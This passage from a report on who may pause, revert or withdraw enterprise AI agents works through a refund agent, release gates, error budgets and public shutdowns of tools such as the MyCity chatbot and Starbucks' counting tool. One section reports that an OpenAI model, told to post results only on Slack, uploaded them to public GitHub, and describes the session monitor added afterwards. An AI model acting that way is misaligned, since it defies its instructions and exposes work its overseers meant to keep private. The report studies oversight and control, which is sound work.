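However, people at OpenAI, not an automatic rule, approved the launch, and they gave too much weight to the numbers. The case therefore supports using people to detect new kinds of fault more than it supports letting them weigh conflicting evidence at the last moment. A rule fixed in advance could have taken the testers' unease into account, for example by holding any release that two of them doubted.

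Such a rule would also delay good updates that testers wrongly felt were slightly off. This one case can't show how often that happens, and OpenAI does not report it. If about every second update feels slightly off to testers, the rule would delay many good releases.

OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, block a launch on the basis of testers' opinions, even if the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The sycophancy evaluations measure something people worried about, so a fixed rule can use the results next time.

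ChatGPT is a supplier's consumer product with far more users than a retailer's agent, so people notice a change in its personality within a weekend. The retailer would have fewer customers to notice a similar fault, but it could revert faster because it has much less traffic to move.

### Mixed designs

In the mixed design described earlier, software removes the refund tool at once and the engineer on call can restore it. If she is slow to respond, employees lose time, but the agent can't issue wrong refunds.

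An automatic stop with a human restart is stricter than a design that lets the engineer restore the tool because the alarm looks false. The agent stays off until someone has shown that the fault is gone, for example by running known-answer probes. This suits a leak of customers' addresses, because restarting too soon could repeat the harm.

A firm can also set two limits instead of one and have a person review results between them. Suppose the retailer grades all 1,000 conversations from one day of its canary. It releases the version if fewer than 50 decisions were wrong, reverts it if more than 65 were wrong, and otherwise holds it at 10% of traffic while someone investigates.

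| True rate of wrong decisions | Released | Held for review | Reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (no worse than before) | 93% | 7% | Almost never |
| 6% | 8% | 69% | 23% |
| 8% | Almost never | 4% | 96% |

Software handles the clear cases almost perfectly, and the person on call sees only 7% of the healthy versions. She gets most versions with a 6% error rate, because one day's count isn't enough to decide those. She can grade another day's conversations or look for a pattern in the errors.

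The fourth arrangement lets a person override the rule if she records her reason. Recording reasons discourages weak excuses and lets the team check whether overriding works. Suppose engineers at the retailer override 20 release alarms and two of those versions turn out to be faulty. That is 10%, below the break-even of 12%, so the overrides have saved money. If the engineers had chosen alarms at random, five or six of the 20 versions would have been faulty on average, and the chance of two or fewer would have been only about 6%. If five of the versions turned out to be faulty, the team should stop allowing overrides for that alarm, or at least require a second person to agree.

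### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Medical researchers have combined rules and judgment in this way for decades. They may need to end a trial early if a drug is harming patients or clearly working, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, as they do with a canary. Researchers therefore use a stopping boundary, which sets in advance how strong the evidence must be at each check. The widely used O'Brien–Fleming boundary, with five evenly spaced checks and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, requires a p-value below about 0.000005 at the first check, 0.0013 at the second and 0.041 at the last.

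An independent monitoring committee sees the results and recommends whether to continue. Committees generally treat the boundary as guidance rather than an order. They also consider side effects, other trials and the quality of the data, which are not reflected in the boundary. For example, if reports of deaths from one group are arriving late, a committee might wait even though the results have crossed the boundary. It might also recommend stopping before the results cross the boundary if patients develop an unexpected, serious side effect.

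The retailer can borrow the idea for slow signals such as cancellations, where a few days of discussion do little harm. The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds are a poor fit for a canary because they require overwhelming evidence at the start, when a bad release may already be doing damage. Trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and the retailer could likewise require less evidence to revert a version than to give it all the traffic.

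A committee also has time that an on-call engineer lacks. If the agent is paying every refund twice, nobody should wait for a meeting.

### Policy engines and release gates

Recent proposals put several of these designs into software, but the tests behind them are limited. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) has language models recommend whether to promote a canary, pause it or roll it back, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A policy engine, software that checks proposed actions against written rules, then decides whether the action can go ahead. It allows a canary rollback without human approval if the confidence score is above 0.8. Some rules apply whatever the score, such as never releasing software with a critical security flaw.

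The models gain autonomy in steps. At first they may only make recommendations. If at least 85% of 30 recommendations are right, they can propose actions for a person to approve. Later stages require 90% agreement over 50 actions and a 95% success rate over 100 deployments. These samples are small, so a model that was right only 75% of the time would pass the first test about one time in ten.

The cut-off of 0.8 is also hard to justify for rollbacks. A model's confidence is not necessarily the probability that it is right. Even if it were, the retailer should revert whenever the probability of a fault is above 12%, so this rule would require a person to approve many reverts that were already worthwhile.

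The results Baqar and colleagues report can't show whether their design works. They tried it on part of an ordinary website, not on an AI agent, and describe the results as "anonymized/simulated". The figures are also inconsistent. The average time to recover from a failure falls from 65 to 48 minutes in the results table but from 72 to 41 minutes in the text, and the share of the models' decisions that people overrode is 12.6% in one place and 14.3% in the other.

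Maiorano tested a gate on a real agent system, a marketing assistant that combined eight specialised agents, but only before its launch. The gate ran a set of test conversations and checked five measures:

| Measure | Target | Rollback limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | At least 80% | Below 56% |
| Context kept across a conversation | At least 90% | Below 63% |
| P95 latency | Under 15 seconds | None stated |
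| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Below 66.5% |
| Answers with sources, where needed | At least 80% | Below 56% |

The gate promoted a version that met every target, rolled back one that fell below 70% of any target, and held anything in between for a person to decide. The same 70% threshold applied to every measure, with the odd result that a version that failed 30% of its safety tests would be held rather than rolled back.

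Over four weeks and 38 runs, the gate promoted 36 times, rolled back twice and never held a version. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only half of the answers that needed sources had them. If the gate hadn't checked for sources, it would have promoted both versions. The study shows that a gate can catch a large fault in something it measures, but not whether a middle zone helps, since no version landed there.

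The gate's verdicts on single test cases also differed from people's. They matched one grader's verdicts on 67% of the 60 cases and the other's on 63%, and the agreement with the second grader was no better than chance. Many of the disagreements probably involved slow responses, because 16 of the 20 cases the gate rejected had exceeded the time limit, which someone reading only the text can't see. Maiorano did not test the gate on live traffic or compare its release decisions with a person's.

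### Which signals suit a rule

No known trial compares a fixed rule with a person on call for enterprise agents, so a firm has to assign its signals on indirect evidence. A rule suits a signal that is clear and warns of harm that is fast or hard to undo. If the harm is slow and the signal ambiguous, waiting for a person costs little and she may find the real cause. When the harm is fast but the signal is unclear, software can take a mild, reversible step, such as requiring approval for refunds, and leave the rest to her. For the retailer, that gives the following assignments:

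| Signal | Speed of harm | Can the firm undo it? | Clarity | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer sees another customer's data | Immediate | No | High, with an exact check | Rule pauses the agent; a person restarts it after tests |
| The agent pays refunds larger than the order | Minutes | Partly | High | Rule removes the refund tool; a person restores it |
| One conversation far exceeds its cost limit | Minutes | No | High | Rule ends the conversation and passes it to an employee |
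| The canary has many more tool errors than the control | Hours | Mostly | High, with enough traffic | Rule reverts; a person looks for the cause in the morning |
| Average refund jumps on both versions | Hours | Partly | Low | Rule requires approval for refunds; a person investigates |
| More wrong decisions in a graded sample | Days | Partly | Medium | Rule for clear results; a person for the middle zone |
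| A model judge's scores fall | Days | Partly | Low | Person, after grading more conversations |
| Escalations rise | Days | Mostly | Low | Person |
| Testers or employees feel that something is off | Unknown | Unknown | Low | Rule holds the release if two people object; a person decides what follows |
| Chargebacks or cancellations rise | Weeks | Rarely | Low | Person, with a stopping boundary as guidance |

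## Who has the authority to stop an agent that earns money?

Pausing the retailer's refund agent costs about $15,000 a day in staff time, so the firm should settle in advance who may order a pause. It has four rights to assign: to raise an alarm, pause the agent, revert it to an earlier version, and resume normal service. If one manager holds all four, an employee who spots a double refund at 3 a.m. has to wait for that manager to wake up and pause the agent.

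### Why the right to pause can sit lower than the right to resume

The bug described earlier, which makes the agent pay every $40 refund twice, would cost about $8,333 an hour, averaged over the day, while pausing the agent costs about $625 an hour. Pausing is worthwhile if the probability of the bug is above 625 / 8,333, or 7.5%, and the retailer should resume once the probability falls below that.

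Waiting an hour for permission to pause the agent costs $8,300 if the bug is real, while waiting an hour for permission to resume costs $625 if engineers have already fixed it. Someone who is awake and watching the agent should therefore have the right to pause it, but the right to resume can belong to someone who takes a few hours to reach.

A senior person can also get other departments to fix the cause of a stop. In *Marc Onetto on his experience with Jidoka at GE and Amazon*, Onetto (2017), who ran operations, describes installing a stop cord on a production line at General Electric. A warehouse worker pulled it because he had one bin of parts left when he should have had two. The cause was an error in a parts list that nobody had corrected for five years. The engineer who could correct it said he was busy, so Onetto refused to restart the line until someone committed to fixing the list.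 The correction took 15 minutes. The warehouse worker was able to stop the line but probably couldn't have made the engineer fix the list.

Reverting an agent depends more on technical knowledge than on rank. Knight Capital's engineers made the firm's losses worse by rolling back the wrong code, so the right to revert should go to someone who knows which version is sound and which parts have to change together.

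Reserving the right to resume for someone too senior also causes problems. If only the head of customer service can restart the agent and she is on a long flight, a false alarm can keep it paused for a day, and the engineer who ordered the pause will hesitate next time. The retailer needs a deputy for her and a deadline for reviewing each pause.

### How many firms could stop an AI system quickly

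ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people who work in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer.

ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process. At least 20% believed they could halt a system within an hour but did not report a documented, regularly tested process for doing so.

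These answers are self-reported, and nobody timed a shutdown. Auditors and privacy specialists may not know what the on-call engineers know, so the 56% could overstate the problem. But the question was about security incidents, where people usually agree that something has to stop. A firm might shut off a hacked system in minutes but argue for days about an agent that refuses too many refunds.

The poll also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), and 20% did not know. Responsibility for harm is different from authority to stop the system, and a board is unlikely to be available if that has to happen overnight.

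### Toyota's cord

In Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), the consultant Mark Graban explains that a Toyota worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light. The line keeps moving to the end of the current work cycle, which gives a team leader between 5 and 30 seconds to come and help. If they solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Otherwise one segment of the line stops, rather than the whole factory as people often say, and a small buffer keeps the next segment going for a while. Toyota UK's *Andon* confirms this in a reply to a reader who had noticed conflicting descriptions of the procedure.

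The cord therefore combines an alarm with a pause that takes effect unless someone solves the problem first. The line stops between work cycles, so nobody has to break off halfway through a task and risk causing new defects. The retailer could similarly let its agent finish a refund it has begun before pausing, so that it doesn't close a customer's return without paying her. If the fault is in the payments themselves, however, the pause should take effect at once.

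### Whether people use the authority

The BBC article *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007) reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. According to Lean Blog, workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan with similar cords pulled them twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The two plants may have differed in other ways, but Ford's workers are unlikely to have had only a thousandth as many problems.

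Ford had also created team leaders to respond to the cord. Its finance department then said it would compare the plant with a sister plant that had none. The leaders might lose their role if the comparison didn't prove its value. Jeffrey Liker, who has written several books on Toyota, told Graban that the old culture won. Liker thinks Ford's approach would have worked with more time, though he says he can't prove it.

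Graban considers futility a more common deterrent than fear of blame. In Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), he argues that people usually fall silent after speaking up several times and seeing nothing happen. He read about sixty online reviews by workers at three Ford plants and found several complaints about pressure to keep the line running. A reviewer at Hino, a truck maker in Toyota's group, wrote that team leaders were so busy covering for missing workers that they could rarely step in to help. Graban warns that a small, unsystematic sample of anonymous reviews can't establish how the plants operate. All of this evidence comes from practitioners, and none comes from an experiment that changed how managers responded and then counted the pulls.

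It still suggests that a firm should check who answers an alarm before telling everyone to raise one. Graban has seen hospitals send "stop the line" reports to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. The retailer could make the same mistake by collecting reports through a form that nobody reads over the weekend.

### Amazon's version for customer service

Amazon gave its customer-service employees the right to stop selling a product. Onetto, who ran the company's operations and customer service until 2013, explains in McKinsey Quarterly's *When Toyota met e-commerce* that an employee can take a product off the website if a customer reports a defect and the computer shows that someone else has already reported it. The employee "doesn't have to ask for authorization from anybody", he says in Lean Enterprise Institute's *How Lean Thinking and Practice, Grounded in Purpose,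 Helped Drive Amazon’s Success*. The product goes to a quality lab. Every week, Onetto and the head of retail reviewed the products that had been off sale for more than two weeks.

In the first case, customers who ordered headphones received hard disks because the supplier had switched the labels. Confirming the cause and relabeling the boxes took a week, so the case would not have reached the executives' review. Senior people stepped in only when a restart was taking too long.

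Baudin (2014), in *When Toyota met e-commerce*, calls the comparison with Toyota far-fetched. A Toyota worker pulls the cord after noticing anything wrong during production, while an Amazon employee responds to repeated complaints about a product that customers already have. The objection to the name is fair, but this difference makes Amazon the closer precedent for a refund agent, whose mistakes are also discovered after they reach the customer.

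Onetto says that 98% of the stops were for a real defect, but he gives no data. His estimates of the benefit also vary, from tens of thousands of defects a year in the McKinsey article to hundreds of thousands of bad customer experiences a year in Onetto (2021), in *Lean at Amazon*, though he may be counting different things. Even if the 98% is accurate, it doesn't show that employees stopped sales often enough, because someone who acted only when almost certain would nearly always be right and still let many defects through.

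Stopping one product also costs much less than stopping a whole service. The retailer can copy this by letting a customer-service employee switch off refunds for one product or payment method while the agent keeps handling everything else. Statistical and machine-learning systems now take products off sale too, according to Amazon's job notice *Sr. Manager, Program Management, WorldWide Andon Cord*, so employees don't have to notice every fault themselves.

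### Google's error budget and its route for disputes

An error budget lets a firm decide in advance when reliability takes priority over new features. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a sample policy from Google for an invented online game. If the service's target is to answer 99.9% of requests successfully, its budget is the remaining 0.1%, which allows 1,000 errors in a four-week period with a million requests. Once the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs until the service meets its target again. If people disagree about the calculation or the response, the chief technology officer decides.

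The policy is explicitly not a punishment. It gives engineers permission to work on reliability without having to win the argument each time.

Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, work through a similar policy in which authority rises in four steps. Software first alerts the reliability engineers, who ask the developers for help if they need it. If the 30-day budget runs out and nobody has found the cause, the reliability engineers can block releases. If the 90-day budget runs out, they take the matter to executives. The policy favours continuing releases, and Google Cloud (2018) calls freezing them a last resort.

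One of Tipton and Bramley's hypothetical cases shows how slow escalation can be. A fault raises the error rate to 0.15%, above the target of 0.1%. By day 16, reverting is impractical because two weeks of daily releases have followed the fault. The engineers don't block releases until day 20, and they go to the executives on day 60.

The retailer could set a budget for wrong refund decisions. If it allows errors in 5% of conversations over four weeks, the budget is 14,000 errors in 280,000 conversations. At its usual 4% error rate, the agent makes 11,200 errors. If a version with a 6% error rate takes over, the rolling four-week total rises by 200 a day and reaches the limit after 14 days. The retailer would have to estimate that total from a graded sample.

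Google's remedy of freezing releases would leave the faulty version in service, so the retailer's policy should also revert the agent. Google's process for disputes is easier to copy. If the head of online sales says the graders were too strict, a named executive can decide within a day, and the old version stays in place until then.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after the model acted against instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains that the company had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, but it uploaded them to a public project on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the upload, but a pause could not undo the disclosure, because other people had already seen the method and went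 on to use it in their own entries.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. Engineers then replayed a small set of cases where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access under monitoring and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention.

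OpenAI writes only that "we paused" and "we concluded". It doesn't say which person or team ordered the pause or approved the restart, or how long the pause lasted. The replay was a weaker test than the fresh sample Lonkar requires for a repaired version, because OpenAI had used observed failures to design the repair. Monitoring after the restart partly makes up for this.

OpenAI divides the rights differently within a single session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm seems false. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, but the person who decides whether to restart wants the task finished. The model is also internal and has no paying customers, so the case doesn't show how readily OpenAI would pause a product.

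After a later pause in August 2026, OpenAI assessed individual workloads before allowing them to resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The retailer could likewise restore the agent's abilities in stages, starting with answering questions, then issuing small refunds, then large ones.

### A decision table for the refund agent

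Lonkar asks that every mandatory check have an owner and a stated action if it fails. The retailer can do the same for each form of rollback. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Action | Who may take it at 3 a.m. | Longest time without review | Who signs the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | Any employee | 10 minutes, then the engineer on call must have replied | Nobody, because the agent is still running |
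| Stop refunds for one product or payment method | Customer-service employee on the night shift | 1 hour, then the engineer on call | Engineer on call |
| Remove the refund tool | Hard threshold or engineer on call | 4 hours, then the duty manager | Engineer on call if the alarm was false, otherwise the head of customer service |
| Pause the whole agent | Hard threshold or engineer on call | 2 hours, then the duty manager | Head of customer service, after known-answer probes |
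| Revert to the known-good version | Hard threshold or engineer on call | Until 10 a.m., then the release team | Release manager, who starts a new canary |
| End the service | Nobody | Does not apply | Senior management |

If a deadline passes without a review, the pause should continue and software should alert the next person up the chain of command. Letting the pause expire would restart the agent before anyone had shown that the fault was gone.

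Suppose an employee on the night shift notices at 3:05 a.m. that the agent has paid two gift-card customers twice. She stops gift-card refunds and raises an alarm. The engineer on call checks the payment ledger, finds double payments on ordinary cards too, and removes the refund tool at 3:20. The agent can still answer questions, and refund requests wait for the morning. The duty manager has to review the decision by 7:20.

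Even a full pause would be cheap at that hour. If 5% of the day's conversations arrive between 3 and 7 a.m., a pause would leave employees with 300 conversations that the agent would otherwise have handled. That work would take 25 hours and cost $750.

In the morning, the engineers fix the bug and run probes with gift cards and ordinary cards. The head of customer service should see the probe results and a list of the overpaid customers before she signs. Because her budget benefits from the agent, the retailer could also require a signature from someone in finance.

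The retailer can test the arrangement by planting a double refund to an invented customer one night. It should measure how long the night shift takes to notice and how long the engineer takes to reply, and check whether the switch removes the tool. If nobody raises an alarm, the retailer should find out whether the employees missed the refund or saw it and assumed nobody would answer.

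## Why do flawed agents stay live, and what finally gets them pulled?

Even a firm that has decided who may stop an agent can leave a faulty one live for months. Stopping it costs money and sometimes embarrasses the people who launched it, while much of the harm falls on others.

### Savings now, harm on another budget

Suppose the retailer has released the version of its refund agent that contains 70% of conversations instead of 60%. It sends employees 1,000 fewer conversations a day but gives 1,150 more customers a false resolution. If employees spend five minutes on each conversation and earn $30 an hour, the head of customer service saves $2,500 on the first day.

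If half of those 1,150 customers come back and reach an employee, her saving shrinks to about $1,060 a day. If the other 575 buy less in future, costing the retailer an average of $10 each in profit, the total loss is $5,750 a day. That loss appears months later in the sales department's figures.

The retailer is losing about $4,690 a day, but its head of customer service is still under budget. The new version works by the figures she answers for, and reverting it would raise her costs at once. The retailer could correct this by having graders estimate the number of false resolutions from a sample and charging her budget $5 for each one. She would then see the loss within days.

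A flawed agent can also harm a company other than the one that chose it. In May 2026, a large Pizza Hut franchisee sued over Dragontail, an AI system that the chain had introduced. *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the franchisee's claim that the system let delivery workers see internal information. The workers allegedly used it to choose orders with larger tips and to bunch orders together, which delayed deliveries. Gizmodo's *Starbucks Abandons Borked AI Inventory Tool That Couldn’t Count* puts the alleged loss at $100 million in revenue.

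### Contracts priced per resolved case

Some suppliers charge for each case their agent resolves. This rewards them for improving the agent, and the buyer pays nothing for conversations an employee has to finish. Both the reward and the buyer's bill depend on what counts as resolved.

If the retailer pays $1 for every contained conversation, the old version earns the supplier $6,000 a day and the new one $7,000, although the new one solves 150 fewer problems. Pausing the agent would end this income. A supplier that also runs the monitoring therefore has little reason to report that containment has become a misleading measure.

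If the retailer pays only when the customer doesn't come back within a week, the supplier still earns more from the new version, even though it's worse. With the return rates assumed earlier, the supplier would earn about $5,430 a day from the old version and $5,860 from the new one, because half of the customers with a false resolution never return. The worse version earns less only if the retailer pays for true resolutions, estimated from a graded sample, in which case the supplier would get $5,400 a day for the old version and $5,250 for the new one. The grading should be done by someone the supplier doesn't pay.

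### Bonuses and public promises

A manager whose bonus depends on how much an agent is used, such as the share of conversations it handles, loses money by pausing it. Firms seldom publish the terms of such bonuses, so it is hard to know how common they are or how much they delay rollbacks. A firm could instead base the bonus on how many customer problems the agent actually resolves. It could also exclude from the bonus calculation any day on which someone paused the agent over a suspected fault, so that a false alarm doesn't reduce the manager's bonus.

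Promises to investors put similar pressure on executives. Santiago Gallino, a professor at the Wharton School, told Rogelberg that many retailers feel pressure to say they are using AI before it can give them real returns. After such an announcement, even a sensible correction can look like an admission of failure. When Klarna returned to human agents, for example, some readers thought it was ending its AI plans.

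Senior people may also hear less about the faults. *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) is a survey by Sinch, which sells messaging and calling services to businesses. In it, top executives in retail were 2.3 times as likely as vice-presidents and directors to say that most of their pilots were succeeding. Among technical leaders, 77% reported rollbacks, compared with 69% of business leaders. Sinch treats these as different accounts of the same events, but its published method doesn't mention matching respondents from the same firm, so some of the gap could come from differences between firms.

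### Staff who have already left

If the retailer pauses its agent, employees have to handle its 6,000 conversations a day, which takes about 63 eight-hour shifts. If the retailer has laid off 50 of the 63 people needed for those shifts, most customers will have to wait. Keeping an agent that is wrong 6% of the time may do less harm than pausing it.

Unlike a bonus or a promise, this pressure also makes a pause worse for customers. Commonwealth Bank could reverse its job cuts within weeks, while the 45 employees were still there. A year later, many of them would have had other jobs. The retailer should therefore cut staff only after the slower harms have had time to show, and it should know how many employees it would need on the first day of a pause.

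### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. Barry Staw tested it with 240 business students in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Each student played an executive at a company with two divisions. Half the students chose which division should get $10 million for research, and the other half learned that someone else had already chosen. All of them then read how the chosen division had done over the next five years. Some students saw good results and others saw bad ones. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

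Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the division they had picked about $13 million on average, compared with about $8–9 million from the other three groups. Personal responsibility apparently explains the difference, because students who had inherited a bad choice saw the same poor results and gave less. The students were spending imaginary money, though, and a manager with a real agent may have more to lose by admitting a mistake.

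Mark Keil, who studies information systems, found similar behaviour in real software projects. His case study *Pulling the Plug* (1995) describes a computer maker that spent years funding a tool its sales staff made little use of. For *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed information systems auditors and concluded that 30–40% of software projects involved some escalation. The figure depends on which projects the auditors chose to describe and how well they remembered them.

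*Turning Around Troubled Software Projects* (Keil and Robey, 1999) examines how such projects end, drawing on interviews with 42 auditors about projects that firms had rescued or abandoned. In most cases, senior managers, internal auditors or outside consultants prompted the change. The auditors may have given their own profession too much credit, but the finding fits Staw's experiment, since the people who prompted the change were not necessarily those who had made the original choice.

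This research is about spending on projects, many of them unfinished, while a live agent may be saving money every day. The research still gives the retailer a reason to have someone other than the manager who launched a version decide whether to keep it.

### When keeping a faulty agent is right

An agent with known faults may still serve customers better than whatever would replace it. If the alternative is a two-day queue or no answer, taking the agent offline could do more harm than fixing it while it runs.

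Let e₁ be the agent's rate of wrong decisions, e₂ the rate under the alternative, N the number of conversations a day, c the average cost of a wrong decision, and F the extra daily cost of the alternative, including the cost of longer waits. Repair in service is cheaper when

(e₁ − e₂) × N × c < F

Suppose the retailer's agent is wrong 6% of the time and employees would be wrong 3% of the time. At $10 per wrong decision, the agent's extra errors cost $3,000 a day. Using employees instead would cost an extra $15,000 a day, so the retailer should keep the agent running while engineers repair it. If a wrong decision cost more than $50 on average, pausing the agent would be cheaper.

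Fixing a flawed agent while it stays live is easiest to justify for a first release, when there is no earlier version to restore. A firm with a sound earlier version can revert to it at almost no extra daily cost.

The holdout described earlier, in which employees serve a random 2% of customers, would help show whether the agent is better than the alternative. Graders would check decisions from both groups without knowing who had made them. They would also have to count customers who gave up waiting, and weight errors by the harm they do. A team repairing the agent also needs evidence of progress, such as results from a fixed set of test questions repeated every week, and a date by which the agent has to pass them.

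### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot to help business owners understand the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was meant to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. It answered questions but took no actions, so it wasn't an agent.

On 29 March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that following the advice of New York City's AI chatbot could mean breaking the law. The chatbot had told them that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Four days later, Mayor Eric Adams said the chatbot would stay online, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). He promised to fix it and to have "the best chatbot system on the globe".

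His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, argued for fixing the chatbot while it stayed live. She compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that she said had made bad mistakes and was now "almost perfected". Earlier that month, the city's commissioner for small businesses had set a stricter standard. Referring to the Air Canada chatbot whose wrong refund advice had led to a court case, he said a government could not risk losing trust "even one time".

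The city added a more prominent warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some answers and apparently limited which questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By then, visitors also had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it.

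These changes restricted the chatbot. To judge whether they were enough, someone would have had to ask it the same questions each month and compare its answers with what business owners could find on the city's website. Neither the city nor its critics appear to have published such a comparison. Wrong answers would need to count heavily, because an owner who gets a confident wrong answer may act on it, while one who finds no answer may ask a lawyer.

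Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026, facing a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had seen the 2024 reporting on the chatbot and suggested cutting it to save money. In late January, Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost about half a million dollars, though he acknowledged that this could not close the gap. By 4 February, 22 months after the first report, the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended".

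The MyCity chatbot was still offline in July 2026, when City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* described how the mayor had used it as a symbol of waste. The city kept other AI tools and expanded some of them. The wider MyCity system cost far more than the chatbot. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* puts spending so far at $100 million, with another $81 million requested for 2026, and calls the system poorly managed.

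The timing fits the research on escalation, because the mayor who had promised to repair the chatbot kept it and his successor, Mamdani, removed it within weeks. But Mamdani also gained politically from closing a project of the man he blamed for the deficit. A new leader can have the same reason to shut down a tool that works, so a shutdown after a change of leadership isn't evidence that the tool was bad.

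In 2025, the City Council passed a law creating an office to assess the risks of the city's algorithms and set up a process for complaints and corrective action. The office would not have launched the algorithms it assessed, so it would have no launch decision of its own to defend. The deadline for setting it up was June, but City & State found no sign of it in July.

### Starbucks' inventory tool

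Starbucks withdrew an AI tool from 11,300 North American stores in May 2026, nine months after introducing it, because the tool kept miscounting stock. Automated Counting, made by the start-up NomadGo, used a tablet's cameras and sensors to count milk, syrups and coffee on storeroom shelves. It recognised objects but made no decisions, so it wasn't an agent in the sense used here, although Fortune's headline calls it one.

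The first public sign of trouble was a video in Starbucks' September 2025 launch announcement. Engadget's *Starbucks abandons its AI inventory tool after only nine months* points out that the video shows the tool missing a bottle of peppermint syrup. GeekWire, summarising an investigation by Fast Company, reports that faults appeared in stores almost at once. Reflections in refrigerator doors doubled the milk count, and a weak Wi-Fi connection could erase a count halfway through. NomadGo said its software had been 99% accurate in controlled tests, but new seasonal packaging could require up to six weeks of retraining.

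Cunningham, who covered the withdrawal for Reuters, reports that the chief executive, Brian Niccol, had blamed product shortages for hurting sales and that the tool was part of his plan to end them. In February 2026, employees told Reuters that the tool made frequent errors. The company replied that the tool had improved product availability, according to PYMNTS's *Starbucks Scraps AI Inventory Tool After Counting Errors*. Both could be true, since frequent but inaccurate counts might still reveal some shortages sooner than occasional accurate ones.

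Starbucks could have settled this cheaply by having employees in a random sample of stores count the same shelves by hand, and by comparing shortages in those stores with shortages in stores that had never used the tool. Releasing the tool in a few hundred stores first would have left enough stores without it for comparison.

On 3 April, Starbucks told NomadGo that it was ending the project. NomadGo's chief executive, David Greschler, said he was completely surprised and blamed a change of leadership and strategy. Starbucks says the tool fell short and the company listened to feedback, though the two explanations could both be true.

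Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* that NomadGo cut much of its 30-person workforce within days, including the technical team that ran the Starbucks account. Starbucks didn't tell its baristas for another six weeks, so the tool stayed officially in use after the people who could repair it had gone. A firm that plans to withdraw a supplier's agent should agree on support until the agent's last day in use, and preferably a little longer in case the firm reverses its decision.

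Starbucks could easily go back to counting stock by hand because baristas could do it and the company had no laid-off stock-takers to rehire. A count by hand took about an hour, compared with the 10 to 12 minutes the tool was supposed to need.

### Public withdrawals since 2024

Several other companies have withdrawn or limited tools after embarrassing faults. McDonald's ended a test of AI drive-through ordering in 2024. The news site SAN reported that this followed videos of the system adding several drinks when a customer wanted one and putting butter or ketchup on an ice-cream order. McDonald's did not give these faults as its reason.

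DPD, a parcel company, acted much faster. In January 2024, a customer got its British chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part at once, while its human staff continued to answer customers. Taco Bell has not announced that it is withdrawing its voice ordering altogether. In August 2025, after videos of absurd orders spread online, it said it was reconsidering where to use the system and that busy restaurants might do better with people taking orders.

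The table adds two cases from 2026 that earlier sections describe in detail. The delay is the time from the first known fault to the decision, or to the change itself if only the date of the change is public.

| Tool | First known fault | What prompted the decision | Delay | Form | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's drive-through ordering | Videos of wrong orders, by early 2023 | The company's review of its test, June 2024 | More than a year | Ended | Probably not; an older speech system |
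| DPD's chatbot | Swearing at a customer, January 2024 | The customer's widely shared post | About a day | Restricted: AI part switched off | No |
| MyCity chatbot | Unlawful advice, reported 29 March 2024 | Press reports at first; a new mayor's search for savings in January 2026 | Days to restrict, 22 months to end | Restricted, then ended | No |
| Taco Bell's voice ordering | Videos of absurd orders, by August 2025 | Complaints and the company's own review | Unclear | Under review, with more use of staff | Unclear |
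| Starbucks' Automated Counting | Missed bottle in launch video, September 2025 | Staff feedback or a change of strategy, April 2026 | 7 months, plus 6 weeks before staff heard | Ended | No |
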